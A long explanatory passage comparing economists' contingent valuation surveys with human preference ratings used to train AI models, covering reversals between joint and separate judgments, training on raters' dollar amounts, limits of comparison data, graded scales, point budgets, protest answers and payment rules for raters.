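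Economists have also found many of the same anomalies when people spend real money. In a standard test of consistency, the value of one good plus the value of a second good to someone who already has the first should equal the value of the two together. Students bidding real money for familiar items such as coffee and pizza failed this test in three of four trials, according to *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (2016). In another experiment with real payments, people valued a pack of orange juice at 2.40 Canadian dollars when they considered it first and 1.67 when they considered it after larger bundles. Real donations to wind power averaged $86 when people answered yes or no to a stated amount, and $36 when they picked an amount from a card.

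Carson takes such results as a defence of surveys, because surveys can't be the cause of a habit that people also show in shops. The results are also a reason for caution about AI ratings, since habits that persist when people spend real money are unlikely to disappear when no money is involved.

Dollar answers can still contain more than an attitude. Carson and colleagues compared survey values with estimates based on behaviour, such as what people spend to reach a fishing site. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, survey values averaged 89 percent of the behavioural ones, and the two correlated at .78. Carson notes that researchers tend to publish some results more readily than others, which may distort the average. Even so, amounts this close would be surprising if people's dollar units were largely arbitrary. The comparison covers only goods whose value shows in behaviour, so it doesn't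 show what people mean by $80 for birds they will never see.

### Judging one answer or two together

The strongest evidence against a fixed order of preferences is that people's judgments can reverse when they see two things together. Kahneman and colleagues asked museum visitors about damage to coral reefs and about multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. Visitors who saw only one problem rated the importance of the reefs 3.78 and the cancer 3.24, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who had already seen the other problem rated the reefs 3.62 and the cancer 4.26. People who see one problem alone tend to compare it with others of its kind, and the reefs seem serious for an environmental problem. When they see both, they notice that one concerns human health.

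*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) explains many such reversals by how easy each quality is to judge alone. In one experiment, one CD player held 20 discs and another held only 5 but had less sound distortion. Most people know whether 20 discs is a lot, but not whether 0.01 percent distortion is bad.

| What people saw | WTP for the 20-disc player | WTP for the clearer player |
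|---|---|---|
| One player, no guide to distortion | $256 | $212 |
| Both players, no guide to distortion | $204 | $228 |
| One player, with the usual range of distortion | $177 | $222 |
| Both players, with the usual range of distortion | $186 | $222 |

The reversal disappeared once people knew the best and worst distortion figures on the market, which is good evidence that missing information caused it. The same explanation fits the bird study. Few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of bird deaths, but anyone who sees 20,000 next to 200,000 can tell which is worse.

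People can even value the worse of two options more highly when each person sees only one. Hsee (1998) asked about a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware and a larger set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and some broken ones. People shown only the smaller set valued it more highly than people shown only the larger set valued theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger. Raters might similarly underrate a long AI answer with several extra useful points and one clumsy paragraph when they score it alone.

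Pairwise comparison should therefore give more weight than single scores or thumbs-up clicks to qualities that are hard to judge in isolation, such as how completely an answer covers a question, and less weight to qualities anyone can judge at once, such as fluency or a friendly tone. Hsee and colleagues cite a parallel from teaching, where students gave slick lecturers with little substance higher marks than duller ones who covered more. Marsh, who reviewed those studies, predicted that students would notice the difference in content if they compared the lectures directly. But comparison helps only with differences people can see. Participants could read the distortion figures, whereas raters comparing two AI answers may not notice a false date in one of them.

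*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two formats for collecting human judgments of AI outputs. People scored replies one at a time from 1 to 7, and people also judged the same replies in pairs, with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results in about 59 percent of 500 human comparisons. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in about 14 percent of all comparisons.

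Much of that disagreement may be noise. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's pairwise judgments with the majority of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between the two formats is about 63 percent. So changing the format seems to have produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

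Another of their results is harder to put down to noise. They trained one reward model on AI comparisons of replies and another on AI scores of single replies, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies from a language model. People judged the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. In pairwise judgments, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the replies one at a time, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared, with gains of about 4 and 5 points respectively.

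Neither format is right for every purpose. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) points out that the reversals alone don't show which way of judging is reliable. Comparison led people to the better dinnerware, but it can exaggerate small differences. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shopper who compares two sets of loudspeakers and picks the ugly set because it sounds slightly better. At home, with nothing to compare it to, the shopper can't hear the advantage but sees the ugly speakers every day.

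Most chatbot users, like the shopper at home, see only one answer. A rater comparing two answers may reward extra detail too slight for users to notice, and accept a stiff tone that would be obvious to them. Comparison is probably the better test of which answer is more complete, but to learn which answer people will be happier with, the developer also needs judgments from people who saw only one.

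## What is lost when no budget forces raters to choose what matters most?

A comparison of two answers to the same prompt shows which is better, but not how much the difference matters. Valuation surveys measure this in money, because a person who spends more on one thing has less for everything else. A developer can't tell from raters' choices alone whether correcting a medical error is worth more than improving two poems. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this missing information can lead to the wrong AI model even when every rating is correct. Their experiments suggest that asking for dollar amounts recovers some of it, although their raters had no budget either.

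### What a budget does

A household that pays $60 for escort ships in Prince William Sound can't spend that money on anything else, so a truthful yes to paying means that the ships matter more to the household than whatever else the money would have bought.

People often forget the limits of their budget when the payment is imaginary. A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) on whether contingent valuation could support damage claims after oil spills. Its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow et al., 1993) listed the lack of a meaningful budget constraint among the method's main problems. Someone might offer $100 to reduce the risk of a spill, then lower the figure when asked what they would give up to pay it. The panel also doubted that the average household would pay even $5 to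 prevent each possible kind of environmental damage, because the total could take up a large part of its income.

The panel wanted surveys to remind people that paying for one programme leaves less for other things. Such reminders seem to have little effect. *Do Reminders of Substitutes and Budget Constraints Influence Contingent Valuation Estimates?* (Loomis, Gonzalez-Caban and Gregory, 1994) compared two versions of a mail survey about protecting old-growth forests in Oregon from fire. Only one version reminded people of their budget and of other forests, but average willingness to pay was the same in both.

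Asking people to divide up a total affects their valuations more than extra wording about budgets does. Kemp, Leamer and colleagues (2017), in *Some findings from further exploration of the “composite good” approach*, surveyed about 2,400 California households on preventing oil spills. Some households valued a much larger group of goods and then allocated part of that value to preventing spills. They allocated markedly less than households that considered oil spills alone. The extra budget wording made only a small difference.

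The smaller amount for oil spills doesn't prove that people weighed their priorities carefully, because stated values hardly rose when the good became much larger, so each part was bound to receive less. Many respondents also struggled to understand how the parts related to the whole.

A budget keeps the total people say they would pay realistic, and it makes them decide what deserves more of the money. Unrealistic totals would do little harm in AI ratings, because reward scores have no fixed unit. But developers do need to know how improvements on different prompts compare. Somewhat encouragingly, Arrow and colleagues report that market researchers have found surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand.

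### A medical correction and a nicer phrase each count as one win

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with an example in which two AI models are compared on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 units each time. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

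The lack of a budget would not matter if training could improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum tested this by tracking 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The model's overall fit to the choices improved, but on 27 percent of the examples the fit was worse at the end than at the start. Some of those declines may be due to chance, but they suggest that training trades some answers off against others.

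The Bradley–Terry formula assigns a larger gap to a pair of answers when raters agree more consistently on which is better, but that consistency is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Nearly all raters will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly all will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula assigns about the same large gap to both improvements. Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, so a developer can't observe how consistent raters would be.

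### The proof with two prompts

The theorem applies to any algorithm whose only information is which answer is better on each prompt. No such algorithm can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models that training could produce.

To prove it, Whitfill and Slocum suppose that training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to one and model B gives the better answer to the other. Now imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about how much each prompt matters. The numbers in this table are invented:

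| | Gain from A's medical answer | Gain from B's poem | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 100 | 1 | A |
| Developer 2 | 1 | 3 | B |

Raters working for either developer would record that A wins on the medical question and B wins on the poem. The two datasets are identical, so an algorithm has to return the same model for both. If it returns A, developer 2 gets the wrong model, and if it returns B, developer 1 does. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because they would also be the same for both developers.

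The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. It also depends on a conflict between prompts. If training could produce a third model with A's medical answer and B's poem, both developers would want it, and ordinal data would be enough to find it.

The proof also does not show that raters must give numbers. Asking raters one more question, "Which of these two improvements matters more?", would distinguish the two developers, because it supplies the missing comparison between prompts. Asking about money is only one way to get that comparison.

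Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a stronger result. They treat a trained language model as a collection of strategies and further training as a way of deciding which strategy to use for which prompt. The prompts are then like voters and the strategies like candidates. The following values fit one of their examples:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
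|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Suppose the model can't distinguish the prompts and has to use one strategy for all of them. Strategy C is the best choice, but it doesn't come first on any prompt. Earlier research showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Strategy A gets four points, C three and B two, so RLHF selects A.

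Zhao and colleagues show that some version of this problem exists for every starting model and every algorithm that uses only comparisons, even with unlimited, error-free data. In the worst case, the best achievable model is better than the selected one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They argue that comparisons particularly disadvantage dependable habits, such as a model checking and correcting its own reasoning, which may look unnecessary on easy prompts but prevent failures on hard ones.

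### Asking raters for dollar amounts

Whitfill and Slocum's five raters included undergraduates and freelancers with experience of rating AI outputs. The pairs of answers came from a public Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The raters put the better answer on top and typed in what they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, which the instructions defined as the most they would be happy to spend. For part of the dataset, the raters instead gave each improvement a value relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

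The raters said naming an amount made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another. They agreed about 67 percent of the time on a small set of pairs that several people judged.

Some of the amounts look sensible. One high amount, 6.34, was for a full answer to a question about data structures, where the other reply was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. One low amount, 0.13, was for a slightly more formal and informative description of the nuclear family. But the first example shows that a large amount needn't mean high stakes, since the bad reply was useless but would hardly have hurt anyone.

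To use these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed what training aims for. Ordinary DPO widens the gap between the better and worse answers in every pair. Their version adjusts the gap to match the stated amount, w, by minimising:

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

Before training, they rescaled the amounts so that a rater who used large numbers would not dominate. They prove that this approach finds the best model if there are enough accurate amounts and a dollar is always worth the same to the rater. A budget is one way to encourage raters to keep the dollar's value constant from one prompt to the next, but the proof doesn't require one.

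Whitfill and Slocum also tested whether the amounts contained useful information. A model trained on them predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is weak evidence, because a model can reduce that error by learning how large the amounts usually are. In a second check, the amounts did not follow the logistic curve that they say the Bradley–Terry formula implies. But that formula describes random variation in choices between two given answers and doesn't specify how the value of improvements should vary across a dataset.

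### How well the dollar amounts worked

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which model they preferred overall. The raters also judged the answers to each prompt, with and without amounts. Training on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, while training on choices alone did so in 83.3 percent.

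The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The amounts led to the right model in 91.7 percent of these and the choices in 33.3 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both methods counted as right when the rater had no preference between the models. The overlap implies 12 such ties. In the other 36 cases, the amounts were right 32 times and the choices 4 times.

This is good evidence that people can express priorities in dollars, but the experiment may overstate how well the method works. A rater who has just typed in three amounts may judge the whole models by adding them up. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the procedure in a pilot, then expanded the one that looked promising.

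In another experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human raters and supplied the exact size of every improvement. Training on these sizes produced answers with a 50 percent higher average reward than training on choices alone. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinary method did after 14,000. This shows how valuable perfect information about these sizes would be, but not whether people can provide it.

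The third experiment used the real dollar amounts to train a full language model. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the rater's preferred answer on examples held back from training. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| How the examples were selected or weighted | Trained on choices | Trained on dollar amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the rater's dollar amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
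| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences mainly of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences mainly of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on dollar amounts did not make the model more accurate overall, but it shifted the comparisons the model got right from style towards substance, as Whitfill and Slocum had hoped. The weighting by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, is the more independent check, because the other weighting rewards a model for learning the same kind of amounts it trained on. But both models did worse than a coin toss on importance and substance, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results.

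The size of the benefit also depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. With a looser setting, the unweighted success rate was 65.0 percent for dollar amounts and 50.0 percent for choices. With a stricter one, it was 34.0 percent for both. Dollar amounts still did better at every setting when examples were weighted by importance.

On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, training on dollar amounts raised the win rate from 3.8 to 5.9 percent. That is about 55 percent more wins, but a gain of only 2.1 percentage points.

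### There was no budget, and nobody paid

Whitfill and Slocum did not collect the money that raters said they would spend. They cite Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical payments are fairly similar, but in that review the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and some ratios were as high as 25. The rescaling would remove the error if raters doubled every amount, but not if they exaggerated some kinds of improvement more than others. Murphy and colleagues found more bias in larger sums, so raters may have overstated large improvements relative to small ones.

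Whitfill and Slocum are also inconsistent about the budget. They open with an illustration in which payments come out of a fixed total for all prompts, but in their conclusion they leave fixed budgets to future work. The instructions they describe mention only the most a rater would spend on one improvement and don't tell raters to consider their total spending. If a rater named an average of one dollar per judgment over 5,000 judgments, those amounts would add up to $5,000, or more than 330 hours' pay at $15 an hour.

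The experiments therefore test stated amounts rather than choices under a budget. Raters may still have kept the amounts in proportion, and the results with three prompts suggest they often did. But they could call every improvement important without taking money away from any other.

It is also unclear whose money the amounts represent. A respondent to the Alaska survey decided what their own household should pay. A rater judging advice about a drug dose probably doesn't need the drug, so they might pay almost nothing for a correct answer. The person who asked might pay hundreds of dollars to avoid a dangerous mistake. The developer might care most about its reputation or a lawsuit.

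Whitfill and Slocum say they want to satisfy the developer's preference, but the instructions asked what the rater would be happy to spend. If one rater imagines being the patient and another answers as a bystander, rescaling their amounts won't make them comparable, because the two would also rank the improvements differently. A clearer instruction would specify whose interests to consider, for example by asking what the correction would be worth to the person who wrote the prompt. But raters would then be estimating how much the correction matters to someone else, and they might estimate it badly.

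### Graded scales

The cheapest alternative is to keep the "slightly better" and "much better" answers that developers usually discard. As Lambert explains, Meta's Llama 2 used them as a margin. A margin, m, changes the reward model's penalty for each pair to:

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(better) − r(worse) − m))))

With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 between the two scores gets the same penalty as a gap of 0 without a margin. The reward model therefore learns larger gaps for stronger preferences. Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

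Someone also has to convert the words on a scale into numbers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a rule that assigns 1 to "slightly better", 3 to "better" and 10 to "much better", although no rater said that a much better answer was worth ten slightly better ones. Adding more levels may not help. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) reports that a finer scale helps when the person using it is consistent and accurate, but not when their imprecision grows at least as fast as the scale.

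Recent tests of graded scales show modest gains. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained two sizes of language model on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people rated how strongly they preferred one response to another. An AI judge compared the models' answers to 800 prompts with those of models trained by ordinary DPO. With the ratings used as plain margins, the smaller model won 50.6 percent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie, and the larger one won 54.8 percent. A rival method that ignored strength of preference but corrected for answer length won 58.9 percent with the larger model. The best results, 61.5 and 65.3 percent, came from combining margins with a length correction and an adjustment for each prompt.

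The ratings of strength did contain information. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one rater per pair and, when all the others agreed on the better answer, checked whether that rater did too. The rater agreed 96 percent of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and every time when they were moderate or strong. But this doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal, or distinguish a large difference in value from one that is merely easy to see, so "much better" could describe both the absence of the spelling mistake and the safer medical advice.

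### Ranking the comparisons themselves

Developers can avoid turning words into numbers by asking only which preferences are stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to put them in the same order. Under reasonable assumptions, these rankings are enough to recover the relative sizes of all the gaps between responses without anyone giving a number.

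Several signs of preference strength were tested on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments of each pair of AI outputs from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. Using raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points. Response times did not help, perhaps because raters also had to answer other questions about each pair.

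Agreement among raters was the most successful signal, but it measures how obvious a difference is. All four would probably agree about both the spelling mistake and the medical error. A reward model can become more accurate by learning from clear cases without learning which cases matter most.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to judge which of two preferences is stronger. Its instructions define a strong preference as one where the chosen answer is clearly better. In their example, someone requests a poem about dogs and the rejected poem describes a cat. The failure is obvious but has almost no consequences. To solve the problem in the two-prompt proof, the instructions would have to tell the judge to pick the improvement that matters more, rather than the clearer one.

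### Points and lotteries

Giving raters a fixed number of points would restore the budget without using money. Voting theorists have studied a version called quadratic voting, in which casting x votes on an issue uses x² credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses a form where everyone receives the same number of credits to divide among several issues. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four.

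The rising cost discourages people from spending everything on their favourite issue. Suppose that each vote on an issue is worth v to a person, and that each credit is worth λ because they could use it elsewhere. They get the most from their credits by choosing x to maximise:

v·x − λ·x²

When x votes on an issue use x² credits, a person does best to cast x = v/(2λ) votes, where v is how much each vote on that issue matters to them and λ is the value of one more credit. An issue that matters twice as much therefore gets twice as many votes. If every vote used the same number of credits, they would do best to put all their credits on the issue with the highest v.

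Raters could spend credits in the same way on a batch of comparisons, giving the most votes to the improvements that matter most. This extension of voting theory still needs testing on raters. One problem is that the value of a credit would depend on the batch. A rater with twenty trivial comparisons might spend all 100 credits on them, making a better phrase look as important as a medical correction in another batch.

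If every batch included the same reference improvement, the developer could use it to rescale the votes, for example if it received two votes in one batch and eight in another. Arrow and colleagues similarly proposed that the government value a few standard oil spills, so that people in later surveys could say whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of these. Whitfill and Slocum's reference improvement worth 1 has the same purpose.

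Lotteries offer another way to compare prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future research. A rater could choose between certainly improving a phrase and having some chance of correcting a medical error. If the two options seem equally good when the chance is p, then:

value of the phrase = p × value of the correction

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, where the improvements are worth 0.2 and 100, p would be 0.002, or 1 in 500. People are poor at judging such small probabilities in valuation surveys, so raters might not give a reliable answer. A developer could instead have raters compare each improvement with a third one of medium importance. If the phrase is worth a 1 in 20 chance of the medium improvement, and the medium improvement is worth a 1 in 25 chance of the medical correction, multiplying the two gives the same 1 in 500. These odds are easier to imagine, but any errors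 in the two answers also multiply.

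## With no payment vehicle, what do raters answer to?

Some respondents to valuation surveys refuse to pay because they object to the payment vehicle, such as a tax, even though they want what the money would buy. Raters of AI outputs can't make that objection, because nobody asks them for money. But an employer pays them and checks their work, and some checks reward raters for giving the answer they expect others to give. Whether this damages the data depends on whose judgment the developer wants to collect.

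### Rejecting the tax instead of the good

A compulsory payment helps make a yes-or-no vote incentive compatible, as Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) note in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*. Donations give people less reason to be truthful. Someone who wants a project might promise money to get it started and then not pay, or promise nothing and hope others pay. Many researchers use donations anyway because they suit most field settings, according to *Individual contributions, provision point mechanisms and project cost information effects* (2018).

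But a compulsory payment can provoke protest zeros. Someone who wants a forest restored might still answer zero because they think the government should pay for it from existing revenue. Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, found that most of the studies they reviewed counted objections to taxation as protests and inability to pay as a true zero. Several studies estimated that protests made up 50 to 73 percent of all zeros.

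*A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys* (Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen, 2013) pooled 38 samples with 52,935 respondents, 11 percent of whom protested. The rate was 3 percent in a survey about bacteria in chicken fillets and 56 percent in one about protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising water. *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) gives a typical rate of about 20 percent. The 11 percent figure is lower partly because it counts every respondent equally and some of the largest surveys had few protesters, including one with only two among 6,422 people.

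Taxes do not always cause protests. Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010), an earlier version of the pooled study with the same title, found fewer protests in surveys that used a tax, after allowing for other differences. Many people object on moral grounds. In Frey and Pirscher's own survey on farm animal welfare, 32 percent of participants protested, but most protesters still offered to pay something.

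Protest zeros can distort the estimate whether economists keep or drop them. Suppose 80 people out of 100 value a good at $50 on average and say so, while the other 20 value it at $20 but answer zero in protest. The true average is $44. Keeping the zeros gives $40, and dropping the protesters gives $50. Economists usually drop them, which is accurate only if protesters value the good about as much as everyone else does.

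### What raters can do if they object

A rater choosing between two answers has no tax to reject and can't answer zero. A rater who objects has to do so in some other way, such as by skipping the item, refusing the work or answering carelessly.

Skipped items create a problem similar to dropped protesters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, for example, excluded comparisons that people marked "can't tell". If raters mostly skip political questions they have mixed feelings about, the remaining answers will come from people with firmer views.

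Refusals could have the same effect. Some raters may decline to read violent or sexual material, so people who tolerate it well would supply most of the judgments about it, and they might be less likely to call it harmful. This is an inference from the research on protesters, but a developer could test it by comparing the ratings that refusers and other raters give to milder material.

Careless answers do a different kind of damage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin on some of the items. If p is the share of careful raters who would choose answer A, and θ is the share of items that raters judge carefully, then:

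observed share for A = θ·p + (1 − θ)/2

Suppose that answer A is better than answer B by one unit, so careful raters choose it 73 percent of the time. If raters judge only 80 percent of items carefully and choose at random on the rest, A still wins, but its share falls to 68 percent and the gap the reward model learns shrinks to about 0.78 units. Random choices move every pair of answers towards a tie, whereas protest zeros lower the value of one particular good. Carelessness is more harmful if it has a pattern, such as always choosing the longer answer, because that can make the worse answer win.

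Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets. It is hard to know how much of this is carelessness, because most preference questions have no correct answer and careful raters can disagree.

### How employers check the work

A rater who earns the same whatever they answer can save effort by answering at random, as Chen and Feng point out in *Carrot and Stick*. Employers therefore use written guidelines, comparisons with other people's answers, and test items with known answers.

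*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the methods that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for their raters and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring raters, they used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff. Anthropic mostly chose raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It did not select raters by agreement, although it banned a few who did very poor work. Both companies may have changed their methods since then.

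Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study test items as an incentive. They use a principal–agent model, economists' standard tool for analysing an employer who can't observe how hard someone works. The employer hides n test items among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus if the rater does well enough on them. The rater decides how hard to work by weighing the chance of the bonus against the effort required.

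If the rater's effort were fixed, the test result would quickly become more reliable as the employer added items. But a rater who knows that a longer test is more accurate can safely work less hard, staying just above the pass mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. At that rate, going from 25 items to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

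The model also implies that test items should have clear answers and look like the ordinary items, since raters could otherwise save their effort for the test. To find such items, Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest picking pairs on which an existing reward model is very confident and having experts check them. Without that check, raters could lose their bonus despite answering correctly when the reward model is confidently wrong, perhaps because it favours long answers.

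They tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of AI responses, two of which were test items, and judged which response in each pair was safer. Participants earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both test items right. For half of them, the test items contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1". The other half saw the same items without the instruction, so nothing marked them as a test.

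| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, for people who passed | For people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden among the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Hidden items separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone was offered one. "Accuracy" here meant choosing the same response as the dataset's original raters, on pairs where a reward model strongly agreed with them.

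### When agreement pays better than honesty

Payment for agreement can give a careful rater a reason to misreport. Suppose a rater prefers answer A but expects 70 percent of colleagues to choose B. The employer pays a 10-cent bonus if the rater's choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Choosing B earns 7 cents on average, and choosing A earns 3 cents. Over 1,000 such pairs, the rater would earn $40 less by answering honestly.

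The incentive is stronger when the bonus depends on matching a majority. If nine colleagues choose independently, each with a 70 percent chance of picking B, a majority will pick B about 90 percent of the time. The rater's bonus then averages 9 cents for picking B and 1 cent for picking A.

Switching votes for money has the opposite effect on the data from carelessness. Suppose that 70 percent of raters really prefer B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two reward scores. If half of those who prefer A switch to B for the money, B gets 85 percent of the votes and the gap doubles to 1.73. The chance that two raters agree also rises, from 58 to about 75 percent. An employer who uses agreement to measure quality would think the data had improved.

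Raters could agree without reading the answers, for example by all choosing the longer one. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that when nobody checks the work independently, raters can earn more by all giving the same low-effort answer than by telling the truth.

These calculations show what raters could gain by changing their answers to agree, not how often they do so. Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for agreement, but their raters' agreement rate doesn't show how many answers the bonus changed. An experiment could randomly assign raters to flat pay or agreement pay and compare how often each group chose the less popular answer.

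### Payment rules that reward honesty

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove that paying raters for agreement makes truthful comparisons the best strategy when each rater's honest choice is more likely to match a colleague's than not. That condition is plausible if everyone is looking for the same thing, such as the more accurate of two summaries, and has no other clue to what their colleagues will say. The rater who expects 70 percent of colleagues to disagree doesn't meet it.

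Chen and Feng propose a rule that removes the reward for answering at random. Suppose Alice compares answers A and B, Bob compares A with a third answer, C, and Chad compares B with C. If Alice chooses A, she gains a point when Bob prefers A to C and Chad prefers C to B. She loses a point when Bob prefers C to A and Chad prefers B to C, and otherwise gets nothing. If all three answer at random, her average payment is zero. If they are all trying to judge the same underlying quality, and Alice thinks A is better than B, she should expect A to do better against C than B does, and so expect to earn more by answering honestly.

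But this rule can also pay a rater less for reporting unusual tastes honestly. If Alice prefers A but knows that her colleagues like B more, she should expect B to do better against C, so she earns more by choosing B.

Effort and truthfulness are separate problems, since a rater can read both outputs carefully and then report the popular choice. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a 2025 workshop paper by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, includes both problems in a principal–agent model of pairwise comparison. They define three properties a payment rule should have, concerning uninformed answers, truthfulness and effort. They also propose a rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but had not yet proved that it has all three.

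An employer could instead check whether a rater's answers are consistent with one another, as Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest. A rater with unusual tastes can pass this check by answering honestly, but a rater who always picks the longer answer can pass it too, so the employer would still need some test items to detect shortcuts.

### Guidelines change the answers too

What an employer shows or tells raters may change their answers, even without a bonus. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three human studies of this effect. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching a destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

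The researchers tried to move people towards judging a route in one of two ways, either by the points collected along it or by how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. The two methods can lead to different judgments, for example when one driver picks up a coin but heads away from the destination.

In the first study, the screen displayed the points or a measure of decision quality for each route, without telling people to use it. In the second, the researchers taught people to judge by one of the two standards. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

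| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, followed by a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small | Too small to distinguish from chance |

Rewording also had unpredictable effects. In a version of the game with random events, one new question was meant to favour a third standard, based on expected results, but the only statistically significant shift was towards judging decisions.

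Following the researchers' standard more closely did not always produce better data. People trained to count points did so, but the reward function learned from their choices led to worse driving than the one learned from untrained people's choices. The paper attributes this to the technical difficulty of recovering rewards from that kind of judgment.

The participants had no preferences of their own about the routes, because the researchers had told them what everything was worth. The studies therefore show that instructions can change how people apply a given set of values, but not whether instructions can make a rater choose a cautious answer they dislike. Developers often ask for that in their guidelines, and raters who want to keep their jobs have a reason to comply.

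### Whose judgment the developer wants

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have. In the first, extension, they apply the developer's judgment to cases that the developer has no time to consider. In the second, evidence, they help the developer find out about something, such as whether an answer is true or what the public thinks of it. In the third, authority, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. A rater who prefers A but expects most others to choose B should respond differently in each role:

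| The rater's role | What the rater should report | Is it a mistake to follow others? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would choose | No, if the others understand the developer's standards |
| Evidence about a fact | What the rater believes is true | Yes |
| Evidence about public opinion, from the rater's own view | The rater's own view | Yes |
| Evidence about public opinion, from a prediction | What the rater thinks most people prefer | No |
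| Authority | The rater's own judgment, as a representative | Yes |

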